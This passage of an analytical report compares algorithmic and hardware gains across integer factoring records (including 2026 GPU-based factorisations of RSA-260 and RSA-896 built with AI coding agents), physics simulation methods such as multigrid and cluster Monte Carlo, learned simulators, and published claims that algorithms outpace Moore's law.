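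The record also depends on which numbers people choose to attempt. *Integer Factoring Records* lists a 176-digit record on 2 May 2005 and a 200-digit one on 9 May. The record jumped because a second team had been working on a longer number, not because methods improved that much in a week. By the NFS formula, the longer number needed about 15 times as much work. Many targets come from a list that RSA Security published in 1991, with cash prizes. The listed numbers are often about ten digits apart, so the record tends to move in steps of that size even when methods improve smoothly.

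### What each record cost

RSA-129 and RSA-260 are named after their length in decimal digits, but RSA-768 and RSA-896 are named after their length in bits, so RSA-768 is shorter than RSA-240.

| Number | Date | Digits | Method | Approximate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | April 1994 | 129 | quadratic sieve | 5,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-130 | April 1996 | 130 | NFS | 1,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-155 | August 1999 | 155 | NFS | 8,000 MIPS-years |
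| RSA-768 | December 2009 | 232 | NFS | 2,000 core-years (2.2 GHz Opteron) |
| RSA-240 | December 2019 | 240 | NFS | 900 core-years (2.1 GHz Xeon) |
| RSA-250 | February 2020 | 250 | NFS | 2,700 core-years (2.1 GHz Xeon) |
| RSA-260 | September 2026 | 260 | NFS | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | September 2026 | 270 | NFS | 30 GPU-years |

The first two figures agree with Pomerance's account of how many steps RSA-129 took (5,000 MIPS-years is about 1.6 × 10^17 instructions) and how much computation NFS saved on RSA-130.

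Later figures are harder to compare because the units changed along with the machines. A core-year on a 2019 Xeon processor is more computation than a core-year on a 2009 Opteron, and both are far more than a MIPS-year. Grace counted a year on a 1 GHz processor as 1,000 MIPS-years because that figure was simple and roughly right. Her graph of computing times dips around 2000, where the units change, so she suspects that a GHz-year is somewhat more than 1,000 MIPS-years.

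Even so, the NFS formula allows a rough estimate of the gain from better code. The second column below gives the growth in work that the formula predicts between two records, and the third gives the growth that the teams' figures imply. The last column gives the improvement, which is the predicted growth divided by the implied growth.

| From | Predicted growth | Reported growth | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
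| RSA-130 to RSA-155 | 29-fold | 8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| RSA-155 to RSA-768 | 6,100-fold | 550-fold | 11-fold |
| RSA-768 to RSA-240 | 2.2-fold | 0.45-fold | 4.9-fold |
| RSA-240 to RSA-250 | 2.7-fold | 3.0-fold | 0.9-fold |
| RSA-260 to RSA-896 | 2.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.2-fold |

The step from RSA-240 to RSA-250 is a useful check on the formula. The same team factored both numbers less than three months apart, with the same software, and reported both computing times in years on the same processor. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reproduces the team's announcement, which mentions tens of thousands of machines around the world. The team had little time to improve the code between the two records, so the formula should predict the growth in work almost exactly, and its prediction is within about 10 percent.

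The 11-fold gain between 1999 and 2009 is the least certain, because it depends on Grace's conversion. If a GHz-year on an Opteron is worth 3,000 MIPS-years instead of 1,000, the gain falls to less than fourfold. The gain also took ten years, with several intermediate records by different teams, so it isn't evidence of a jump.

Part of the 4.9-fold gain by 2019 must be due to faster processor cores. Fabrice Boudot and five colleagues, who factored RSA-240, did an experiment that helps separate that part from the rest. *RSA-240 Factored* (Schneier, 2019) reproduces their announcement of two records, the factorisation and the computation of a *discrete logarithm* of the same size. Computing a discrete logarithm means finding an unknown exponent in arithmetic with remainders, which a variant of NFS can do.

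The previous discrete logarithm record, from 2016, was for a 768-bit number. Boudot's team ran their sieving program on the same kind of machine as the 2016 team. They concluded that sieving for their larger problem would have taken 25 percent less time on that machine than the 2016 team reported for the 768-bit number. By the formula, it should have taken 2.2 times as long, so the software had improved about threefold in three and a half years. The team credits variants of the algorithm and well-chosen settings. This is the only fixed-hardware comparison in the series, and it is for discrete logarithms rather than factoring. If factoring code had improved at least as much since 2009, faster cores account for less than a factor of two of the 4.9.

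The gains from 1996 to 2020 multiply to between 35-fold and 175-fold, depending on how much of the gain in the two doubtful rows one attributes to hardware. That is 16 to 24 percent a year, on top of what the switch to NFS had already saved.

### Two records in sixteen days

The RSA-250 record stood for six and a half years. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke* quotes Emmanuel Thomé, who had worked on RSA-250. He expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation, close to the factor of 2.6 that the formula gives, and called the feat "certainly feasible" though not easy.

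Early coverage could only guess at Lu's method until he published a technical account on 9 September, which kjfriedo summarises in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* on the Czech site Root.cz. Lu used NFS, starting from CADO-NFS, the same open-source program the RSA-250 team used. He moved the computationally heavy stages, including lattice sieving and the linear algebra, to GPUs, which was the new part. Devin, Cognition's AI coding agent, helped to write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. Lu stresses that he found no new mathematical attack.

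The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days. Sieving accounted for 3,813 of them, choosing a polynomial for 643 and linear algebra for 467. The sieve produced 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, because lattice sieving can find the same relation from more than one starting prime. The final table had 656 million rows, compared with about a million for the 1996 records, and each row had only about 150 nonzero entries.

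Lu estimates that renting the GPUs would have cost about $414,000, at $3.50 per GPU-hour, but the job ran on spare capacity. The answer came about two weeks after the main computation started, so about 350 GPUs were running on average.

RSA-896 followed on 19 September. Weis (2026), who works at Anthropic, gives the two factors in *RSA-896* and says he found them "with Claude", the company's AI model. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and the factorisation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that this factorisation also used idle GPUs.

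An anonymous tracking site, *Is RSA broken?*, also lists RSA-270 as factored by Lu in November 2026, again with NFS on GPUs. It lists the factors as verified but gives no cost. RSA-270 has as many digits as RSA-896 but is slightly smaller, so factoring it did not set a record.

### New hardware, better code or more money

Higher spending explains little of the burst. If renting a processor core costs 5 cents an hour, the 2,700 core-years for RSA-250 would cost about $1.2 million. RSA-260 was harder to factor but cost a third of that by Lu's estimate, and RSA-896 would have cost about $920,000 at Lu's price per GPU-hour. At 2 cents an hour per core, RSA-250 would have cost about $470,000. RSA-896 would then have cost about twice as much as RSA-250, but it needs 6.7 times the work.

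The main change was in the cost of sieving, which Lu says became about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known method before it. With the 2020 software, RSA-260 should have taken 7,000 to 8,100 core-years, depending on whether the formula or Thomé's estimate is used. At 5 cents per core-hour, that comes to between $3.1 million and $3.6 million, or seven to nine times Lu's figure, which is roughly consistent with the claim. At 2 cents per core-hour, the saving is only about threefold, so the tenfold figure needs some caution.

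Splitting the saving between code and hardware is harder. The old program does not run on a GPU and the new one does not run on an ordinary processor, so nobody can simply compare them on the same hardware. First-order methods for linear programming raise the same difficulty. Two other tests would help. Running the 2020 software on a 2026 processor would show how much ordinary processors had improved, and running Lu's program on a 2020 GPU would show how much of the saving was already possible then.

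The second test would probably show that much of it was available. GPUs were already in wide use when the RSA-250 team did its work, and moving parts of NFS to them was an old idea. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* describes using a GTX 580, a gaming card from 2010, for the step that factors what is left of a candidate after the sieve has removed the small primes. One card could do this step for several four-core processors at once. The researchers left the sieving on the processors because it needs a lot of memory, whereas Lu moved the sieving to GPUs as well.

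On this evidence, the burst came mostly from new code for existing hardware, though newer GPUs must have helped. It doesn't clearly qualify as a jump. If sieving became exactly ten times cheaper and nothing else improved, the whole computation became about eight times cheaper, since sieving still took 77 percent of the GPU time. Part of that gain also came from the hardware.

The second record shows almost no further gain. Scaling up Lu's GPU time by the formula gives an expected 35 GPU-years for RSA-896, and Weis reported about 30. That difference is too small to mean much, as the two may have used different GPUs. The record went up by ten digits because Weis had more computing power, up to 2,048 GPUs according to *Is RSA broken?*. Two people at different companies succeeded within sixteen days of each other after such a long gap, so the barrier had evidently been the programming work, which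 AI agents had made easier.

The burst also looks smaller when compared with progress over a longer period. Between 2009 and 2020 the record rose by only 18 digits, or 1.8 a year. At that rate, the 20 digits gained in September 2026 would have taken about 11 years. At Grace's rate of 5.5 digits a year, they would have taken less than four. If the record had kept to her rate after 2009, it would now stand at about 324 digits instead of 270. Progress may have been slow that decade partly because the prizes ended in 2007 and few people had a reason to spend a million dollars on computing time.

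### Attacks on 1,024-bit keys

The next target of practical interest is a 1,024-bit key, an old size that some systems still use. The formula gives 30 times the work of RSA-896, and *Is RSA broken?* gives the same figure. That is about 900 GPU-years, or $28 million at Lu's price. The true cost could be higher, because the final table would be much larger and the GPUs would have to exchange more data. Nobody has publicly factored such a key with NFS, but a large company or a government could now afford to.

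Forging an RSA signature can take much less computation than factoring the key. The signature is a number that only the holder of the private key should be able to compute, and anyone can check it with the public key. In 2007 researchers described a way to forge some signatures without finding the private key. In September 2026 a team became the first to do this publicly on a key of this size, using 1,380 core-years, according to Schneier in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*. The method cannot forge signatures that include padding, the extra formatting that most systems add before signing. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, names privacy services from Apple and Cloudflare as possible targets but considers the attack not very practical yet.

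Schneier calls the method "somewhat faster than factoring", which seems an understatement. By the formula, factoring a 1,024-bit key with 2020 software would take about 550,000 core-years, 400 times as much as the forgery. But this difference doesn't count as a speedup here, because the two tasks are different. Someone who has factored a key can also read messages encrypted with it.

The result does show that a published idea can take many years to be put to use. The method was nineteen years old, about as old as some of the ideas that the CPLEX team collected for version 6.5. Cost was probably one reason for the delay. In 2007 a computation of this size would have been among the largest ever done in cryptography, since RSA-768 took about 2,000 core-years on slower processors two years later. By 2026 it cost roughly $600,000 at 5 cents per core-hour. Dating progress by the first successful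 run would show a sudden advance in 2026, although the method dates from 2007 and the hardware had become cheaper gradually.

Kovacs reports that Google DeepMind's work of November 2026 lowered the cost of forging 1,024-bit signatures as well as that of factoring keys. The factoring result applies to keys in bulk. Someone factoring many keys can share some of the search among them, so the average cost per key falls as the number of keys grows. Cryptographers had already analysed this approach in theory.

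Whether this counts as algorithmic progress depends on the task. On the same hardware, factoring a thousand keys now takes less computation, but the method does not reduce the work of factoring a single key. A series that records only the largest number factored would not show the improvement. Like Green and colleagues' specialised SAT solvers, the method helps only when there are many related problems to solve.

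### The rumours of November 2026

In late November a much bigger claim spread. According to BigGo Finance, Aaronson cited several sources as saying that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a way to factor large numbers in polynomial time on ordinary computers. Such a method would be a bigger improvement than any in this record. Going from RSA-896 to a 2,048-bit key multiplies the work by about 35 billion with NFS, but would multiply it by only 12 with, for example, a method whose running time grew as the cube of the number of digits.

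No such method has appeared. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation from either company by 25 November, and Aaronson soon played the rumours down. BigGo Finance identifies the six Google papers of that week as a likely source of the excitement. The new bound for Google's algorithm overtakes the proven bound from 1992 at about 60 trillion bits, or 18 trillion digits, but it never overtakes the NFS formula. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, wrongly implies that the algorithm would start to compete with NFS at that length.

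Cryptographers have since set up a 21-member panel, CIRG, to assess such claims and calm false alarms. Its first statement, which *Is RSA broken?* had linked to by 1 December, concerns Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography, a family of systems meant to replace RSA. A company or an intelligence agency could secretly have a better factoring method. But as of early December 2026, nobody had published a general method that factors large numbers faster than NFS, and each of that year's record factorisations used NFS.

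## Physics simulation: equation solvers, sampling methods and learned models

Physics simulation tasks vary from field to field and have approximate answers, and there is no equivalent of the SAT Competition or the list of factored numbers. The clearest evidence therefore concerns a few operations that many simulations share, such as solving an equation on a grid, advancing a system through time and drawing random samples of its possible states.

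### The Poisson equation

The Poisson equation describes, among other things, the electric potential that a set of charges produces. On a cubic grid with n points per side, it becomes n³ equations with n³ unknowns. Each equation sets the value at one point equal to the average of its six neighbours, plus a term for any charge at that point.

*Elimination* is the method taught in school. The program solves one equation for one unknown, substitutes the result into the other equations, and repeats until one unknown is left. Removing an unknown links its neighbours to one another, so the equations soon become much longer. If the program works through the cube layer by layer, each unknown ends up linked to about n² others, and removing it takes about n⁴ operations. Removing all n³ unknowns therefore takes about n⁷ operations.

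*Relaxation* starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each value with one calculated from its neighbours. Take a metal rod with one end at 0 degrees, the other at 100, and three points in between. Each new value is the average of the two beside it, and the correct temperatures are 25, 50 and 75. If the program starts with all three points at zero and works towards the hot end, the first sweep gives 0, 0 and 50, the second 0, 25 and 62.5, and the third 12.5, 37.5 and 68.75. The effect of the hot end spreads slowly, and a cube with n points along each edge needs about n² sweeps. In 1950 David Young showed that moving each value past the calculated one, by a carefully chosen amount, reduces this to about n sweeps.

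*Conjugate gradients* changes all the values at once, and chooses each change so that it does not undo the progress of earlier ones.

Relaxation quickly removes errors that vary sharply from point to point but is very slow to remove smooth ones. *Multigrid* therefore runs a few sweeps and then transfers the remaining error to a grid with half as many points a side. The smooth error varies more sharply from point to point on that grid, and in three dimensions a sweep takes an eighth of the work. The program repeats this on ever coarser grids until the problem is trivial, then carries the corrections back to the finest grid. All the coarser grids together add about a seventh to the work, because 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 1/7.

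Keyes (2008), in *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing*, gives a date and an operation count for each method. The last two columns below show results for n = 64, using base-2 logarithms and no constant factors.

| Method | Date | Operations | Operations at n = 64 | Gain over previous method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 1947 | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion | |
| Relaxation with Young's overshoot | 1950 | n⁴ log n | 100 million | 44,000-fold |
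| Conjugate gradients | 1971 | n^3.5 log n | 13 million | 8-fold |
| Full multigrid | 1984 | n³ | 262,000 | 48-fold |

The total speedup is a factor of n⁴, which for n = 64 is 2^24, or about 16.8 million. That would cut a six-month calculation to a second. Keyes points out that computers doubling in speed every 18 months would take about 36 years to improve by the same factor.

Hardware speed doubled 24 times at a fairly steady pace, but the doublings from better methods came in three steps. The two largest steps account for 88 percent of the logarithmic gain, whereas they would account for 67 percent if all three were equal. Both are well above the tenfold threshold for a jump. Writing down n³ answers takes at least n³ operations, so any gain since 1984 has had to come from smaller constant factors.

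The size of each step depends on n, so a gain quoted without a grid size means little.

| n | Relaxation step | Conjugate gradient step | Multigrid step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,000-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold | 66,000-fold |
| 64 | 44,000-fold | 8-fold | 48-fold | 16.8 million-fold |
| 256 | 2.1 million-fold | 16-fold | 128-fold | 4.3 billion-fold |

Conjugate gradients therefore counts as a jump at n = 256 but not at n = 64.

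The choice of starting point inflates the total gain even more than the grid size does. Elimination at n = 64 would have required storing about a billion numbers, which no computer of 1947 could do. Plain relaxation, which dates from the nineteenth century, needs about n⁵ log n operations, or 6.4 billion. With relaxation as the starting point, the gain to multigrid is about 25,000-fold (fewer than 15 doublings) instead of 16.8 million-fold.

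Progress was also less orderly than the dates suggest. Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel published conjugate gradients in 1952, and John Reid's 1971 paper revived it for large problems. Radii Fedorenko described multigrid in the early 1960s, and Achi Brandt made it practical in the 1970s. The table's count for conjugate gradients also assumes *preconditioning*, which transforms the equations to make them easier to solve. Without it, the method needs about n steps, no fewer than Young's relaxation.

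The table also leaves out Fourier methods, which Roger Hockney applied to the Poisson equation in 1965. On a cube they need about n³ log n operations, so almost all of the gain on this task was available nearly twenty years before the table's last entry. Multigrid reduces the operation count by only about another factor of six, but it can handle many irregular problems, whereas Fourier methods need a simple shape and a uniform material. The size of the gain therefore depends on how narrowly one defines the task, as it does with specialised SAT solvers.

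### Fusion simulations

The Poisson comparison also appears in the first volume of *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2003), a report by a large group of US scientists. It puts the gain from algorithms at a factor of more than a million over four decades and notes that the gain grows with the size of the problem. The U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation Volume 2* (2004) contains the fusion figure on which Grace based most of her estimate for physics simulation.

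The report was meant to win support for such work, and it calls for "major, new, carefully balanced investments." The fusion chapter began as Jardin (2003), in *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report*, which asks for 100 to 1,000 times more computing power and about $20 million a year for 5 to 15 years. Writers seeking this funding had good reason to choose examples of fast progress.

The figure plots the "effective speed" of simulations of magnetically confined plasma, the hot gas in a fusion reactor. Neither version of the chapter defines the term, but it appears to mean the speed a computer would need to get the same result with the older method. If a machine performs a billion operations a second and a new method needs a tenth as many, the effective speed is ten billion operations a second. A straight line shows the effect of faster hardware alone, and the curves above it add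 the effect of better methods.

Several of these methods allow longer time steps. An *explicit* program calculates the next state directly from the current one, which works only if no wave crosses more than about one grid cell per step. Plasmas carry waves that move far faster than the instabilities researchers want to study, so an explicit program spends most of its time following waves of little interest. An *implicit* program can take longer steps because it solves equations that link the current state to the next one. If each step is 200 times as long and takes 20 times the work, the simulation runs ten times as fast.

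Keyes (2005), in *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing*, explains two of the advances marked on the figure. "Partially implicit" programs filtered out the fastest waves, but slower waves still limited the time step. "Semi-implicit" programs treated all the waves implicitly, so only the slower transport of heat and particles limited the time step.

Grace read the figure as showing that better methods had raised effective speed about as much as hardware had, so she attributed roughly half of the progress to each. Her reading is fair, but the figure is weak evidence because, as she notes, it comes with little explanation and the examples were probably selected. She also refers to "a variety of physics simulations" in her summary, but the figure covers only magnetic fusion.

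Three major US fusion simulation programs spent well over 90 percent of their computing time solving systems of linear equations, so a better solver could speed up the whole simulation.

| Program | Change | Speedup of production runs |
|---|---|---|
| M3D | multigrid in place of a simpler preconditioner | about 5-fold |
| NIMROD | elimination in place of conjugate gradients | about 5-fold |
| AORSA | new formulation of the equations | 27-fold |

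AORSA's improvement was a jump if both versions ran on the same machine. It also cut the storage needed from 780 gigabytes to 26. The other two improvements were not jumps, although NIMROD ran 100 times faster in two-dimensional tests.

NIMROD's gain came from returning to elimination, the oldest method in the Poisson table. Its equations were so hard to solve that reliability mattered more than the theoretical operation count. According to *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, the change was equivalent to three to five years of hardware progress. Xiaoye Li had written the original solver as a graduate student, but the NIMROD team learned of it only when a joint project brought the two groups together. CPLEX 6.5 had similarly gained from ideas that were published but unused.

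The largest gain reported for a complete simulation was for a methane flame. The flame's thin edge needs a very fine grid, but most of the surrounding gas does not. *Adaptive mesh refinement* adds grid points where the solution changes quickly and removes them elsewhere. The researchers also rewrote the equations to exclude sound waves, which hardly affect such a flame but require tiny time steps. Together, the changes reduced the computation by a factor of 10,000 compared with the standard method on a uniform grid. This gain came from at least two ideas that researchers had developed over about a decade. Keyes later credited all of it to adaptive grids, which would make it look like a single large jump.

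The new program also used the hardware less efficiently, because adaptive grids are hard to divide evenly among thousands of processors. It ran at a small percentage of the machine's theoretical speed, so measuring progress in operations per second would have shown a decline.

Forecasts of future gains were even more ambitious. With an explicit program and a uniform grid, simulating ITER, the large fusion reactor under construction in France, would have needed about 10^12 times more computation than simulating a small reactor. A plan that Keyes presented in 2008 aimed to make up this difference within ten years.

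| Source of the expected gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Faster and more efficient processors | 1.5 |
| More processors working in parallel | 1.5 |
| Adaptive grids | 4 |
| Implicit time steps | 3 |
| More accurate formulas for each grid cell | 1 |
| Grids that follow the magnetic field | 1 |

The figure for adaptive grids looks too high. It was justified on the grounds that less than 1 percent of the reactor's volume needs the finest grid and the rest can use a resolution about 100 times lower. But if 1 percent of the volume keeps the finest grid, that part alone takes 1 percent of the original work, so the saving cannot exceed a hundredfold. For a 10,000-fold saving, the fine region could fill no more than 0.01 percent of the volume. The same slides report that an implicit prototype for one plasma problem ran about five times faster than the explicit program, far short of the thousandfold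 gain in the plan.

### Sampling magnets near a phase transition

Many physical systems have too many possible states for a program to examine them all, so *Monte Carlo* methods draw random samples instead. The standard test case is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of *spins* that each point up or down. Neighbouring spins that point the same way lower the energy, and states with lower energy are more likely.

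A simple program considers one spin at a time. It flips the spin if that lowers the energy, and otherwise flips it with a probability that shrinks as the energy increase grows. After enough flips, each state appears with the correct frequency. But successive states are almost identical, so the program has to run for a long time to produce each effectively independent sample.

The wait becomes much longer near the temperature at which the system turns magnetic, because patches of aligned spins form there at every size up to the whole grid. A spin inside a patch rarely flips, since it would then point against all its neighbours, so patches change mainly at their edges, which drift at random. On a two-dimensional grid with L spins a side, the wait grows roughly as L^2.17.

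Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang found a way round this in *Nonuniversal Critical Dynamics in Monte Carlo Simulations* (1987). Their method has three steps:

1. Look at every pair of neighbours that point the same way, and link each pair with a fixed probability. For the two-dimensional model at its transition temperature, this is about 59 percent.
2. Group all spins connected by links into clusters.
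3. Toss a coin for each cluster to decide whether all its spins point up or down.

Large patches can now flip in a single step. Flipping a cluster may raise the energy along its edge, but the linking probability exactly offsets this, so the states still appear with the right frequencies. Ulli Wolff simplified the method in *Collective Monte Carlo Updating for Spin Systems* (1989) by growing one cluster from a randomly chosen spin and always flipping it. A random spin is more likely to belong to a large cluster than a small one, so the program more often flips the patches that single flips change most slowly.

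Swendsen and Wang found that when they flipped clusters of spins together, the wait between independent samples grew only as L^0.35 in two dimensions and L^0.75 in three, where L is the side length of the lattice. With single flips in three dimensions, the exponent is 2.03, so the speedup there is roughly L^1.28, ignoring constant factors.

| Spins a side | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
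| 64 | 1,900-fold | 200-fold |
| 256 | 24,000-fold | 1,200-fold |
| 1,000 | 290,000-fold | 6,900-fold |

Cluster methods brought one of the clearest jumps in any of these fields. They were useful at once because physicists were already simulating grids large enough for the speedup to be substantial, whereas the number field sieve took years to become useful because its advantage was small for the numbers people could then factor. Cluster methods help less away from the transition, where there is little slowdown to remove. In *spin glasses*, where neighbours pull a spin in conflicting directions, the basic method tends to link almost all the spins into one useless cluster.

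The U.S. Department of Energy volume gives an even larger figure and credits the observation to the physicist David Landau. According to the volume, faster computers improved simulations of spin systems by three orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, while theory and algorithms added another seven. Grace quotes this as anecdotal evidence.

Judging by the original papers, a speedup of seven orders of magnitude was possible but not typical. At the growth rates above, cluster updates alone would be ten million times faster only on a two-dimensional grid with about 7,000 spins a side. A three-dimensional grid would have to be far larger. Other methods added to the gain, such as the one Alan Ferrenberg and Swendsen published in 1988 for reusing samples from one temperature to calculate results at nearby ones. But the seven orders must still refer to a favourable case, and the passage does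 not give the grid size or the quantity the programs were calculating.

The hardware figure looks too low. One page earlier, the same chapter equates Moore's law with ten doublings in 15 years. At that rate, hardware would double almost 17 times in 25 years, a gain of five orders of magnitude instead of three. The algorithms' gain of seven orders of magnitude would still be larger, but by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

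### Simulating quarks

Random sampling is also central to simulations of quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the quarks and gluons that make up protons and neutrons. Lattice QCD replaces continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid and draws random configurations of the gluon field on it.

More realistic simulations need far more computation. The U.S. Department of Energy volume estimates that the work grows with the seventh power of the fineness of the grid, so halving the spacing multiplies it by 128. Halving the mass of the lightest quarks multiplies the work by nearly six. Physicists therefore simulated quarks much heavier than the real ones and extrapolated the results.

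At the field's 2001 conference in Berlin, Akira Ukawa used the experience of two Japanese collaborations to forecast the cost of future simulations. The forecast rose so steeply towards realistic quark masses that physicists called it the "Berlin Wall". Five years later, Leonardo Giusti's review *Light Dynamical Fermions on the Lattice* compared it with the cost of a new method by Martin Lüscher. For 100 independent configurations in a box 3 femtometres wide, the two formulas are approximately

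2001: 5 × (20/m)³ × (0.1/a)⁷

2006: 0.05 × (20/m) × (0.1/a)⁶.

Here m is the mass of the light quarks in MeV, a is the grid spacing in femtometres, and the result is in teraflop-years. One teraflop-year is a year of computing at a trillion operations per second.

| Quark mass (MeV) | Spacing (fm) | 2001 forecast | 2006 formula | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 640 | 3.2 | 200 |
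| 4 (close to the real value) | 0.1 | 625 | 0.25 | 2,500 |

The ratios for a mass of 20 MeV are the most reliable, because Lüscher and his colleagues had run simulations at nearby masses. The last row extrapolates both formulas well beyond the masses they were based on. Because the unit counts operations instead of running time, faster computers do not explain the difference.

The improvement came largely from separating quick calculations from slow ones. A lattice QCD program changes the whole gluon field through a series of small steps, calculating a force at each step. The part of the force due to light quarks takes by far the most work. In 2001 Martin Hasenbusch showed how to split this part by introducing an artificial heavier quark. The heavier quark contributes a large force that is quick to calculate, leaving a small remainder that is slow to calculate but can be updated less often.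 Lüscher achieved a similar separation by dividing the grid into blocks and treating the interactions within blocks separately from those between them.

Carsten Urbach and colleagues soon achieved similar results with a comparable amount of computation, using a version of Hasenbusch's idea without blocks. The hundredfold gain therefore did not depend on a single insight. It is unclear whether any one method brought a tenfold gain, because the comparison is between 2001 and 2006 and omits the versions in between.

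The forecast failed because it assumed that the algorithms would stay the same. The U.S. Department of Energy volume used similarly steep growth rates in 2004 to argue that US researchers needed a hundred times more computing power within a few years, but it also mentioned one of the opportunities that the forecast left out. Between 70 and 90 percent of the computing time went into repeatedly solving a large system of linear equations, and its irregular coefficients had prevented physicists from using multigrid. Ronald Babich and colleagues overcame that problem in *Adaptive Multigrid Algorithm for the Lattice Wilson-Dirac Operator* (2010) and removed most of the slowdown at small quark masses. By then, multigrid had been used for simpler equations for about thirty years.

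### Learned simulators and weak baselines

A newer approach is to train a neural network on the results of a conventional simulation to predict later states directly. The network can skip many small time steps, and papers often report that it is hundreds or thousands of times faster than the conventional simulation.

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim identified 76 papers that claimed a neural network beat a standard method on equations related to fluids. Sixty of them, or 79 percent, compared the network with a weak baseline. Some ran the conventional program at much higher accuracy than the network, and others used a slow conventional method when a better one was available. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers seldom publish negative results.

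A difference in accuracy can account for a large speedup. In three dimensions, doubling the grid spacing typically makes a conventional simulation 16 times faster. If a network is ten times faster than the fine-grid simulation but only as accurate as the coarse-grid one, it is slower than the conventional program at equal accuracy. A slow baseline also exaggerates the speedup, just as measuring progress on the Poisson equation from elimination instead of relaxation exaggerates the progress.

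The strongest evidence since the review that learned simulators can work comes from weather forecasting. The baseline there is unusually good, because national weather centres have spent decades improving their physics-based models and compare every forecast with the weather that follows. Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2024) that their model GenCast beat the leading European system on 97 percent of 1,320 measures. GenCast produced a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on a single AI chip.

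Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the leading physics-based models in the 2025 Atlantic season, its first in live use. One season is a small sample, but the model made its forecasts before anyone knew where the storms would go, so nobody could have picked favorable cases afterwards.

Even these successes are hard to compare with the speedups from multigrid or cluster sampling. A better forecast of a storm's path is an improvement in accuracy, and expressing it as a speedup requires knowing how much computation a physics-based model would need to match it. Perhaps no amount would be enough, if the physics-based model's errors come from its treatment of clouds or from gaps in the observations. The speedup would then have no definite value, as with a SAT formula that an old solver never finishes.

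Accuracy also has several dimensions, so a single figure for equal accuracy would hide differences between methods. Multigrid and elimination solve the same equations, and a user can make the multigrid answer as precise as necessary by running more cycles. A trained network's accuracy can't be adjusted this way. The network may predict a hurricane's path well but its strength less well, and it may fail on conditions unlike those in its training data.

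The move to GPUs mixes software gains with hardware gains, as in linear programming and factoring. Rewriting the conventional program for a GPU would give a fairer baseline, but it can take years.

As with Go programs, the running time excludes the computation used for training. If researchers need 10,000 conventional simulations to train a network, the network saves no computation until people have used it at least 10,000 times. A weather model that runs several times a day for many users can quickly save more computation than its training required, while a network built to study one reactor design may never do so. Learned weather models are also trained on decades of observations that physics-based programs have combined into a consistent record, so part of their performance depends on computation done with the older method.

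## Whether algorithms have gained as much as hardware

In most of these records, better algorithms brought gains comparable to those from better hardware over the same years. Two general claims are based on cases like these. Grace estimated that algorithmic gains were 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) made a stronger claim in its December 2010 report, *Designing a Digital Future*, writing that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors.

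### The advisers' evidence

The claim appears in a one-page box titled "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law". The advisers mention speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics, but concede that progress there is hard to quantify because it is partly a matter of quality. They instead give figures for Grötschel's production-planning problem, which by his account would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The advisers also cite a roughly 30,000-fold algorithmic gain in MIP between 1991 and 2008.

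The 82-year figure was almost certainly calculated. In Bixby's test on a much newer computer, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days, and 1,000 times that is 82 years. The algorithmic factor therefore comes from timing different versions of CPLEX on the same computer, while the hardware factor looks like a round estimate of how much slower a 1988 computer would have been.

The MIP figure matches Bixby's total for CPLEX, a total that probably overstates the average speedup. So both of the advisers' numbers seem to come from the history of one company's solver. The planning problem was also an extreme case, even for linear programming.

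The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. The Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) quotes the computer scientist Edward Lazowska as saying that algorithms make even the gains of Moore's law "look trivial". *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an early draft of Sherry and Thompson's 2021 study, quotes the advisers' sentence without the words "in many areas", which the published version restores.

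### Putting the cases on one scale

The advisers' claim and Grace's differ less than they appear to. In the planning problem, the speedup from algorithms was 43 times the speedup from hardware, which fits the advisers' phrase "vastly exceeded". Measured in doublings, however, algorithms contributed about 15 and hardware about 10, so the algorithmic gain was only about one and a half times as large.

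The table compares several cases in this way. Robin Hanson, in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013), quotes the figures for sparse linear systems (sets of equations in which most coefficients are zero) and the n-body problem (predicting how objects move under one another's gravity).

| Case | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain | Algorithmic gain as a share of hardware gain, in logarithms |
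|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's planning problem, 1988–2003 | 1,000-fold | 43,000-fold | 154% |
| Linear programming, 1988–2004 | 1,600-fold | 3,300-fold | 110% |
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 20-fold | 9-fold | 73% |
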